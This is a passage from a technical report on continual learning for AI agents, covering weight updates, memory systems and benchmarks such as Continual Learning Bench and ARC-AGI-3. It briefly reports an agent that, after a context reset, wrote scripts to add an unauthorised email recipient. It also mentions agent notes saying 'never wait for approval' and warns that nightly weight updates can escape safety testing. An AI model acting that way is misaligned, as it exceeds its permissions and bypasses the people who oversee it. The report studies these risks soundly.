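The saving in memory could be large. In a version with 760 million weights, only 88 million, or about 12%, change. If the share were the same in a model with 70 billion weights, each user's copy of the changing weights would take about 16 GB however long the project lasted, compared with 0.9 TB for the six-week cache in Llama's design. But nobody has tested the method at that length. Six weeks of speech would need around 2,900 updates, compared with about 128 for a text of 128,000 tokens. Training before release also takes 3.4 times as long as usual on the short texts that make up most of it.

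Google's Titans design has a similar aim. According to Transformer, a small memory module updates its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Hazy Research pointed out in 2025 that designs like this need training from scratch, had no results from large models, and did worse than attention on tasks that depend on recall.

### Training an attachment instead

Cartridges, Hazy Research's small trained KV caches, change a model's stored state rather than its weights, but the method uses the same training procedure and runs into some of the same difficulties. A cache trained on a document's raw text could recite the document almost perfectly and took up 107 times less memory than an ordinary cache, but it answered other kinds of questions badly. This is the third case in which training on raw text taught a model little it could use, and again training on generated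 questions and answers fixed most of the problem.

Training one cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. An agent that trained one each night on the day's work would use four chip-hours a night, and more with a larger model. Hazy Research also joined pairs of separately trained cartridges, and the model could answer questions that needed both documents. That result doesn't show whether thirty cartridges, one for each workday of a six-week project, would work together.

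On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam unrelated to the document, the model's score fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA adapter got larger. With the trained cache, it fell only to 54.3%. Changing the weights may therefore be the worse choice for remembering one project's documents.

### An agent that trains while its user is in a meeting

None of the experiments so far involved an agent doing a job, but MetaClaw, a framework from researchers at four American universities, comes closer. It learns in two ways at different speeds, according to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*.

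When the agent fails a task, a separate model reads the record and adds a short rule to the agent's standing instructions, which applies from the next task. Most rules are about writing times in the right format, making a backup before destroying anything, or following the naming conventions. The weights change later, when a LoRA adapter is trained by reinforcement learning on the agent's recent work. This update briefly interrupts the agent, so a scheduler waits until the user seems to be away, based on set sleeping hours, an idle keyboard and mouse, and meetings in the user's Google calendar. Training uses only the data collected since the last rule change, because older data would penalise the model for mistakes that the new rule has already fixed.

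The researchers tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays, or almost nine working weeks. The model Kimi-K2.5 scored 21.4% without MetaClaw and 40.6% with both its written rules and its weight training, close to the 41.1% that GPT-5.2 scored with neither. The rules alone improved Kimi's accuracy by up to 32% in relative terms, which would take 21.4% to about 28%. On tasks where software checks the finished files, Kimi's pass rate rose from under 5% to about 16%, mostly because of the weight training. This is probably the best evidence that weight updates can add something that written rules don't, since a model may know a rule, such as a file-naming convention, and still get the file wrong.

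In a chart of 30 of the simulated workdays, the version with both kinds of learning peaked at nearly 80% accuracy around day 19, but after day 25 every version fell sharply, including the ones that learned nothing. The Decoder attributes the decline to harder tasks. If that is right, the cause wasn't catastrophic forgetting, but five weeks of accumulated lessons still didn't prevent the drop. GPT-5.2 also gained much less than Kimi because it already knew more of what the rules contain, so a strong model might get little from this sort of learning. The researchers warn that the tasks are simulated and that the numbers won't carry over directly to real users.

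Companies currently offer something more limited than on-the-job learning. Google's Vertex AI, a platform for building AI applications, lets customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, but customers have to collect the examples and start the training themselves.

### What a few weeks of one project can teach

MetaClaw's benchmark provides about 21 scored questions a day, much more feedback than real projects offer. The billing developer had ten code reviews from which to work out what her lead meant by "simple", and the user in the earlier example said only once that the tax rounding should not change.

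Lin and colleagues single out learning a preference from a single message as especially hard. The data is scarce and narrow, and repeated training steps on it are more likely to damage the model's general abilities. Their method paraphrases each fact to produce more data, which works for a fact like "the invoicing job locks the records until 5 a.m." It doesn't help much with the lead's taste, because sixty paraphrases of one review contain no more information about her taste than the review does.

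Feedback is also hard to interpret. A user who accepts a change without comment may like it or may be in a hurry. Errors can also take weeks to appear. If an agent moves the tax calculation and this turns out three weeks later to have spoiled the month-end invoices, an agent making 300 requests each working day has made about 4,500 more by then. A single bad score for the whole period doesn't identify the request that caused the error. OpenClaw-RL, a related system from Princeton, trains on whatever follows an action, such as the user's reply or a test result. This gives it more feedback, but some of it will be misleading.

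Self-distillation suffers less from this, since Shenfeld and colleagues get a training signal for every token the student model writes. But it needs a good demonstration, and they leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. The best training data for a project is a clear correction with an explanation, which is also what an agent can most easily save as a note. Weight updates would have the biggest advantage over notes when nobody can write the lesson down. The agent then has to learn from many examples of good and bad work, and six weeks may not provide enough of them.

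A provider could pool the experience of thousands of projects. That would be enough data to teach a model general skills, such as using a popular payments system, but not the preferences of one lead developer, such as what they mean by "simple".

### Separate weights for each customer

Tandon and colleagues distinguish between a chatbot that its developer retrains every hour and a person, whose brain learns from one life. At any given moment, the chatbot is the same for everyone. Project-specific learning has to work as it does in a person, so each customer or project needs its own weights.

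At two bytes per weight, a full copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 GB, most of the fast memory on an Nvidia B200. Providers keep costs down by running many users' requests through one copy, whereas a customer with a private copy would pay for a chip that sits idle whenever they aren't using it. LoRA adapters mostly avoid this problem because users can share the large frozen model, and each adapter takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. Hazy Research notes that serving many users' adapters efficiently still requires custom software, while a trained cache fits into systems that providers already run.

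Small adapters hold less, though. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter may be enough for a six-week project, since the agent mostly needs adjustments to skills it already has. Adapters are also tied to the weights they were trained on. If the provider releases a better model in week four, the customer has to train a new adapter or stay on the old model, whereas a folder of notes works with either.

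Privacy, like project-specific learning, is a reason to keep each customer's weights separate. The cartridge that could recite its document shows how completely a small trained store can hold private text. If a provider trained one shared model on every customer's projects, a competitor might be able to extract some of that text. Separate adapters prevent this, but they also prevent the provider from pooling what is learned across customers. Adapters also make deletion harder. A user who regrets telling an agent something can remove the line from its notes, but removing it from an adapter would usually mean training the adapter again without that data.

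### Testing a model that keeps changing

Before release, developers test a model for dangerous abilities and for whether it refuses harmful requests. The results apply only to the weights they tested. If the weights change every night, the model a customer uses in week six is not the one the developer tested. A company that updated a separate model for each of 10,000 customers every night would produce 300,000 versions a month. It could run automatic tests on all of them, but it could not give each one the weeks of expert probing that a new model gets.

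Training can change a model in ways the trainer didn't intend. Shenfeld and colleagues took a model that reasons at length before answering and fine-tuned it on medical questions with only the final answers. This unintentionally taught it to reason less. Its responses became 29% shorter, and its accuracy on the same medical task fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%, so the choice of method matters a lot. But their six standard tests for forgetting cover things like general knowledge, coding and following instructions, and none of them checks whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. A method that scores well on these tests could still weaken a model's safety training. According to Transformer, enough updates from even well-meaning users would probably do this.

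Today's agents already change after testing when their notes change, for example when an agent writes "never wait for approval". But a person can read the notes and delete that line, and the underlying model is still the one that passed testing. After a weight update, a person can look for such a change only in the agent's behaviour.

A provider can confine updates to a small adapter, run a fixed set of safety tests after each one and go back to the previous version if any test fails, though this loses whatever the agent had learned since. It can also test the update procedure (U in the earlier formula) as well as the model itself (θ). Before release, testers could feed the system weeks of hostile, careless or contradictory feedback and measure how far its behaviour drifts. That wouldn't cover every customer's version, but it would give some idea of how bad the worst ones could get.

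## Testing whether agents improve across a sequence of tasks

In the MetaClaw tests, Kimi-K2.5 with on-the-job learning scored about the same as GPT-5.2 without it. Kimi had gained about half of its score on the job, which the researchers could tell only because they also tested it without MetaClaw.

Most benchmarks don't test whether agents improve across a sequence of tasks. They wipe the agent's memory before every task and average the scores, so they measure what an agent can do without experience from earlier tasks, and a high score may come entirely from training.

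### Gain

A score that rises over a sequence of tasks is better evidence of learning, but the later tasks may just be easier. Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, therefore has every agent attempt the same tasks in two ways. In a stateful run, the agent keeps its experience from one task to the next. In a stateless run, it starts each task with nothing. Its gain on task t is

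gₜ = (stateful score on task t) − (stateless score on task t)

An evaluator can test an agent on the tenth task in a sequence both with and without experience from the first nine. The task's difficulty for that agent affects both scores, so the difference between them shows how much that experience helped.

Scores in different subjects come on different scales, so Asawa and colleagues also divide by the room the agent had to improve:

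normalised gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

Suppose an agent's average score is 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1.0. Its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger agent that scores 0.80 in both runs is much more useful but has learned nothing. If the stronger agent instead improved from 0.80 to 0.85, its normalised gain would also be 25%, because 0.05 is a quarter of the possible 0.20. A negative gain means that experience made the agent worse.

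### Tasks with something to learn

Stringing existing benchmark questions together doesn't make a test of learning. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) gives the example of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problems were written independently, so there is no particular reason solving one should help with the next.

Continual Learning Bench includes a task only if it meets three criteria. The first is headroom: agents start well below the maximum score and can't close the gap with knowledge from training. The second is a hidden structure that the problems share, such as a codebase's layout or an opponent's habits. The third, which Asawa and colleagues call a learning mechanism, is that earlier problems give the agent evidence it can use later, such as error messages or failed tests. Two or three experts in each field also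 checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains:

| Task | Length | What the agent does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Reports which parts of a radio band are in use | Transmitters that go silent for long periods |
| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Repairs two open-source projects in as few steps as possible | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
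| Disease studies | 20 datasets | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients | How differently coded studies fit together |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Answers with as few queries as possible | Table names, formats and quirks |
| Poker | 120 hands | Plays opponents who follow fixed strategies | Each opponent's weaknesses |
| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Predicts furniture sales in three shops | Lasting growth rates and price effects |

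### A database that changes halfway

The database task shows best how this works. The agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

1 − (exploratory queries used) / 15

Asawa and colleagues made the database confusing in the way that old company databases often are. Its column names are cryptic abbreviations. Electronics prices are in whole cents, but prices in the other two product groups are in dollars. One group lacks a table that the others have.

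The eighth question in their example asks how many verified purchases there are in Electronics. An agent that remembers that these reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and that the column vrf marks verified purchases, needs one query and scores 0.93. An agent that has to work this out again might need three queries and would score 0.80, which is 0.13 lower.

After question 20, the database migrates to a new format. The old table of product attributes gets a "_legacy" suffix and loses some of its rows, and the timestamps of the musical instrument reviews become separate year and month columns. An agent that queries a table under its old name gets an error, so it can at least tell that something has changed. The price change is more dangerous because the new Electronics prices are in a second column and the old column remains, so a query written from memory runs normally and returns outdated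 prices.

### What the agents gained

Asawa and colleagues compared six ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the full history in the context window. In the notepad system, the model updates its own notes at every step. The other four are the memory systems Mem0 and ACE and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every system except Codex had five stateful runs per task. Scores in the table are normalised so that GPT-5.4 without any experience is at zero and the maximum is 100%.

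| System | Model | Normalised gain | Normalised score | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $32 |
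| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15 |

The best system closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Dedicated memory systems did no better than using the full history. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 tied with the full history, while the notepad and ACE gained less than half as much, and ACE cost over three times as much to run. The margins of error are too wide to say which of the top few systems is best.

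The full history probably had an advantage because these tasks are fairly short. A six-week project would expose the limits of in-context learning, but Asawa describes these tasks as medium-horizon and says they may not have pushed in-context learning far enough to do so.

The averages also hide big differences between tasks. Applying the formula for normalised gain to the totals that Asawa and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives:

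| Task | Full history | Claude Code | Notepad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Disease studies | 7% | −13% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% |
| Average | 25% | 24% | 18% |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the best system's average gain. Some of that gain may come from having more data rather than from learning. Each year the agent receives the past year's sales for one of the three shops, and the older files disappear. An agent that saves copies will forecast better than one that sees a single year, even if it understands the business no better. In the terms used earlier, the saved files are persistent state.

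In poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands with no memory, and 115 when it kept a notepad. Opponents change four times during the task, so the notes may have described the wrong opponent for much of the time. All the systems struggled with the disease studies, and most had gains close to zero or below it. This is also the only task that gives agents no score between problems. The only evidence they get is whether the studies agree with each other, which is somewhat like working on a long project where nobody grades each day's work.

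On the bug-fixing task, which is the closest to the billing developer's job, four of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without it. The small gains are also hard to trust, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. The per-task margins of error on gain are identical to those on the stateful score, so they leave out any noise in the baseline. Without experience, GPT-5.4 scored from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, depending on which system it ran in. That spread is larger than ten of the twelve gains on this task. Some of it may be a real difference between the systems, but repeating the baselines a few times would have shown how much.

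The public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI lists the same costs as the paper but different gains, with no explanation for the difference. On the leaderboard, the full history and Claude Code, both with Sonnet 4.6, tie for the top gain at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gains 22.4% against 18.9% for the full history, a lead smaller than the paper's margin of error. The notepad gains 15.6% with the same model, twice the paper's figure. The safest reading is that the full history works about as well as the best memory systems on tasks of this length.

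### Stability and plasticity

An agent can fail to benefit from experience because it loses what it knew or because it won't change its mind. Researchers call the ability to keep useful knowledge stability and the ability to take in new information plasticity. Asawa and colleagues split the normalised gain into one part for each, using the points at which a task changes, such as the database migration or the arrival of a new poker opponent. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems. They weight each part by its share of the problems:

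stability = (share of first problems) × (average gain on them) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

plasticity = (share of other problems) × (average gain on them) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

A hypothetical agent averages 0.20 on the 40 database questions without experience, leaving 0.80 of headroom. The first problems are questions 1 and 21. The agent gains nothing on question 1 because it has no experience yet, and loses 0.20 on question 21 because it relies on its old notes, so its average gain on the two is −0.10. On the other 38 questions it gains 0.30. Its stability is (2/40) × (−0.10)/0.80, or about −0.6%, and its plasticity is (38/40) × 0.30/0.80, or about 35.6%. These sum to its normalised gain of 35%.

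On the paper's tasks, the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information than the full history and Claude Code, which had the most plasticity. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gains came after they had seen some of the new conditions.

The stability and plasticity scores don't measure quite what their names suggest. If the agent remembers on question 30 that most of the tables didn't change, that is stability in the ordinary sense, but the formula counts it as plasticity. And because only two of the 40 database questions count towards stability, a serious mistake just after the migration barely affects the total, though on a real project that mistake might do the most damage.

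### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests larger pieces of work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task is a series of five assignments, called levels. More than 50 experts wrote the tasks, using real files and 19 simulated applications such as email and Slack.

In one ladder, a team's chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor core. At level 1, the agent compares the old version with the latest one and lists the fixes that affect the chip. At level 2, it uses that list to explain why a counter on the chip gives wrong readings. It then adapts the fixes to the old version, proves to a security architect that they work, and finally writes up the known faults for customers who bought earlier chips.

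An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it never reaches count as failures. It works through all 120 ladders in a fixed order and keeps its notes and skills throughout. In the first trial it can submit once per level. In the second, an agent that fails learns which broad category of requirements it missed and can submit again.

Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of harness and model. It passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission. With two, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 ladders. The median improvement from feedback and revision was 5.3 percentage points. With two submissions, the median combination passed 62.5% of the first levels but completed only 8.3% of the ladders.

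A 5.3-point improvement from an extra submission is small. At level 1, the median pass rate rose from 55% to 62.5%, which means the second attempt fixed about one in six failures. If the failures were mostly bad luck, it should have fixed around half. So agents mostly failed for reasons they couldn't correct even after learning roughly where the problem was. One combination did slightly worse with the extra submission (10.0% against 11.3%), which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise.

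This design does not separate learning from prior ability. Opus 5 might lead because it learned most from the earlier ladders or because it was the strongest model at the start. The difference between the two trials doesn't isolate learning either, because it combines the effects of feedback and a second attempt. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would need a matched run that resets the agent before every task, as Continual Learning Bench's stateless run does.

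The change in results across levels doesn't show whether agents are learning. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the average checklist grows from 19 items at level 1 to 37 at level 5. An agent that gets each item right 98% of the time, independently, would pass about 68% of the time at level 1 and 48% at level 5 without becoming any worse at the work. However, agents that pass one level become more likely to pass the next as the ladder goes on. That could be learning, or it could be that only easy ladders and strong attempts get that far.

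The software around the model mattered more than the feedback did. With two submissions per level, six models averaged 28.2% in the open-source harness Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in another, OpenClaw. Better memory might explain some of that gap, but so might better tools.

The benchmark could support a cleaner test, because an agent can start at any level with the files that earlier levels should have produced. Researchers could give one agent only the files and another agent both the files and the experience of making them, then compare the two at level 4. The difference would be much closer to what a person gains by working on the project from the start.

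### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests learning within a single environment. An agent gets a simple turn-based game that it has never seen, with no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve all of the games. The benchmark tests learning more directly than most do, because agents should have little relevant knowledge to bring.

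GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harnesses differed in what the model could keep between actions. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carries forward notes that it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the agent's private reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

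OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in promoting its settings, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

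These two scores roughly approximate a paired run, with partial memory in place of none. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with its own notes and 98.6% with the fuller record, so the better memory closed nearly all of the remaining gap to 100%. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness and 35.2% in the standard one. If that setting turns private reasoning off, retaining earlier reasoning can't explain the difference, and much of the benefit must come from keeping a better record of the game.

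The comparison also shows that a change of harness can easily be mistaken for a change in learning ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Patel complains that models learn very little from each experience in training. Within a game, however, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a frontier model can now learn quickly from a few attempts while its weights stay frozen. But Astra did so only when the harness kept most of its experience, and even the best model did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes. A six-week project has far more experience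 to keep, and its goals are less clear than a game's. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### How far these tests are from weeks of work

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench range from 12 sales forecasts to 120 hands of poker. The ladders in *Continual Learning Exam* contain more work, but with two submissions per level, Opus 5 spent only about 59 hours on all 120 ladders, or half an hour per ladder. Asawa and colleagues plan to add longer sequences, which they say would cost more and be harder to validate.

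*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Apple in which a simulated clock skips the time when an agent is idle, so a month-long scenario takes a few hours to run. In tests of ten combinations of harness and memory on seven existing benchmarks, adding a separate memory system did not reliably beat the memory already built into the harness, which fits the results from Continual Learning Bench. Although a scenario can cover a month of dates and interruptions, the agent may do less than a month of work in it.

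Other benchmarks vary the kind of work. AgentCL, from Shu and colleagues (2026), builds controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning. It tests memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). In that paper's own benchmark, every task is a small machine-learning research project. The agent proposes ideas, runs code and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget, and the researchers measure how experience of earlier projects changes its starting point, exploration and result. These tasks are closer to the NanoGPT contest, where most of what people learned was which ideas didn't work.

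Of the three benchmarks with full results here, only ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people. Snorkel AI is still measuring human performance on some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench, so nobody knows yet whether 25.4% is far below what a person would gain. Even a perfect learner couldn't reach the maximum in the database task, because that requires answering every question, including the first, without any exploratory queries. A person would also score well under 100%, so agents are closer to human performance than to the maximum, but we don't know by how much.

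Neither benchmark included weight updates, so the results don't show whether methods like self-distillation would do better. Asawa would like developers to train models from the start to keep learning after release, instead of adding a learning method to a finished model, but he presents this as a hypothesis.

Paired runs are also harder to set up within a single long project, because on day 20 of the billing work even a stateless agent needs the code written in the first 19 days. A reasonable version would give both agents the code and withhold the notes, summaries and history from one of them. The difference in their performance would then measure the value of what the agent learned, apart from what it built. If each run took six weeks, five runs with those records and five without would take 60 weeks of agent time to measure one system on one project.

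## Repeated mistakes and failure to revise beliefs

A low gain shows that an agent learned little from its experience, but identifying its mistakes requires reading the record of a run. Asawa and colleagues published excerpts from two runs of Continual Learning Bench, and other researchers have built tests that isolate particular mistakes. Some of these mistakes look like poor learning, while others, such as not rereading a page, are more ordinary faults that developers might fix without giving agents a new way to learn.

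### Overreacting to the latest result

In the benchmark's sales forecasting task, each group of products grows at a constant rate, so a good forecaster should settle on an estimate and change it less and less. One agent did the opposite with a king-size bed frame sold in New York. After eight rounds its latest score was 0.945 out of 1. It decided that it had been forecasting too many sales and flattened its forecast. The next score was 0.936, and it decided that it had forecast too few:

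| Year | Forecast in round 9 | Forecast in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 230 | |
| 2036 | 228 | 321 |
| 2037 | 227 | 371 |
| 2038 | 227 | 430 |
| 2039 | 228 | 499 |
| 2040 | | 580 |

The score combines 75 forecasts into one number, so a drop of 0.009 is almost no evidence about one bed frame. The agent also gets a year of sales from one shop each round, which may have prompted the change, but one year shouldn't outweigh everything before it. If an agent has seen eight equally informative years with average growth of 8%, followed by one with no growth, its best estimate is still about 7%, the average of all nine.

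The second excerpt comes from the disease task. The 15th of the 20 datasets lacked the variables that define 28 of the 36 groups of patients. Earlier datasets had included family history, cognitive tests and a protein ratio, which the agent could have used to estimate survival for these 28 groups. Instead, it dismissed those groups as "cohort definitions from a different study schema that don't apply here" and gave them all the average survival in the current dataset. It scored 0.005, compared with an average achievable score of 0.162.

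Both agents made much the same mistake, relying on the newest data and neglecting older evidence, although Asawa and colleagues call the first case a failure of stability and the second a failure of plasticity. In the disease task, the relevant evidence was still in the agent's notes, so a bigger memory wouldn't have helped.

### Holding on to an outdated belief

Asawa and colleagues also saw the reverse, in which models formed a wrong belief about the database early on and kept it after learning that their answers were wrong. A test in *EnvOS* (2026), which examines agents that operate websites and applications, helps explain why an agent might do this. Information the agent needed changed during the task without notice, and Claude Opus 5 failed all ten runs. In ten matched runs, the review step before the agent submitted its choice showed the current information, and Opus 5 succeeded every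 time.

So Opus 5 could easily revise its belief, but it didn't go back to check whether it needed to. A person who had read the page a few minutes earlier might well have made the same mistake. In a related test that did notify the agent of a change, seven of eight runs succeeded. The agent reread the page before choosing in those seven runs, but not in the one that failed.

Agents may also check their work less as a run goes on. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per user request late in the session than early in it. *LongDS-Bench* suggests that agents increasingly rely on results they have already produced, which makes early errors harder to catch. Some of the drop is probably harmless, since an agent that has already loaded and cleaned the data doesn't need to do it again.

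### Repeating a failed action and losing an instruction

The most basic mistake is to keep trying something that has already failed. It seems to affect weaker agents most, such as the data-analysis agents that got stuck in repetitive runs after compaction.

Stronger agents are more likely to repeat a poor choice that nobody has pointed out. In one programming problem, Claude Opus 4.7 first used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth version, it was reading them with its own code. Seven options each had a nearly identical pair of branches, one for each way of typing the option, when a single shared function would have handled them all. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240.

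An agent can also lose a correction or an instruction when its context is summarised, as in the email test where an agent deleted messages after compaction. A similar loss seems to have happened inside OpenAI. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an entry for 17 October 2026 from the company's public index of reports about its own agents. After a reset in the middle of a task, an agent started an unrelated, malicious email task. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and the agent's permissions after every reset, before the agent can use any tools, which would not change how the model learns.

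### Code that gets worse as the agent extends it

The option-reading example comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), which tests what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier decisions. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. At the first step, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later step, it gets a new specification and has to extend its own program. The harness keeps the agent's files between steps but not the conversation, so every step is a new session. The agent never sees the tests or its results.

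In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later steps add two more languages, then searches based on the code's structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second step and again at the fifth.

Orlanski and colleagues count a step as strictly solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier steps, and as solved in isolation if it passes all the tests for the new step. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with 29 steps strictly solved (14.8%) and 55 solved in isolation (28.1%). On the 26 steps it solved only in isolation, the new features worked but something from an earlier step didn't.

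Across the models, agents passed the core tests on 64.6% of first steps and 35.5% of last steps, while the cost per step more than doubled. The later steps may have required harder features, so these results don't prove that the agents' earlier code was the cause. A better comparison would have some agents start the same step with well-written code instead of their own.

The benchmark also measures the code itself. Its main measure, structural erosion, is how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function has a mass:

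mass = C × √L

where L is its number of lines and C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly one more than the number of decisions it makes. Then

erosion = (total mass of functions with C above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

A program with one 100-line function of complexity 30 and ten 16-line functions of complexity 3 has an erosion of 71%, because the large function has a mass of 300 out of a total of 420 and the small ones have 12 each. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 public Python projects. A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. It averaged 44% for the agents and 19% for the public projects.

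Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the public projects' histories, so people's code also decays, though less often. Orlanski and colleagues estimate that it decays about five times more slowly, but they compare a benchmark step, which adds a whole feature, with sampled changes of all sizes.

Telling the agent to avoid a list of bad habits improved its code from the start. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, below the average for the public projects. However, its code still tended to get worse from step to step, and it strictly solved only 9.2% of steps, down from 14.8%. This suggests that erosion was not what was limiting its score. Messy code might do more harm over a longer project, since GPT-5.5 took about six minutes per step and finished a typical problem in little over half an hour.

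### Sessions that never reset

*No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) tested agents that keep their conversation, files and memory from one task to the next. The task sequences came from GAIA2, which tests general-purpose assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as files and earlier errors built up, according to *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026). Froger and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks, a method they call Seq-RL. The trained agents were more reliable, even on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures for the decline or the improvement, so it is unclear how much of the problem the training removed.

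This seems to conflict with Continual Learning Bench, where most agents did better with experience than without it. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Asawa and colleagues designed Continual Learning Bench so that earlier problems help with later ones, whereas the tasks in GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro are meant to stand alone. An agent that works through unrelated tasks collects clutter and old errors without learning much of use. A six-week project should be closer to the tasks in Continual Learning Bench, though it will also produce clutter.

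In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, agents that kept their experience of earlier machine-learning projects had an advantage over agents that started afresh when time or computing budgets were tight. The advantage shrank with bigger budgets because the fresh agents could partly catch up within a task. Agents with earlier experience sometimes applied an old lesson to a project where it didn't hold. Some also found a strong solution early and later replaced it because of unreliable test results.

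### What causes the failures

There are four main explanations, and each predicts that a different change would reduce the errors:

| Explanation | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| Too little training on long sequences | Train on long sequences before release, then freeze the weights as usual |
| Weak feedback | Tell the agent promptly and precisely what is wrong |
| The agent's own errors stay in its context window | Start a new session with the same files and an accurate summary |
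| Frozen weights | Update the weights during the run, in cases where the other changes haven't worked |

More than one could be true, and the best evidence so far is for the first two.

Developers usually train agents on separate tasks, so an agent gets no reward for an action that helps three tasks later. Seq-RL does reward such actions, and its reported success suggests that the usual training was part of the problem. In a parallel from robotics, *CRONOS* (2026) compared policies trained with frequent scene resets and policies trained with few. Both did about equally well on the first task of a sequence, but on the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time with few resets and 26% with frequent ones. By the fourth task, its success rate was nearly twice as high with few resets. The agents in both studies presumably ran with frozen weights after training, so any errors the training removed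 weren't an unavoidable result of freezing the weights.

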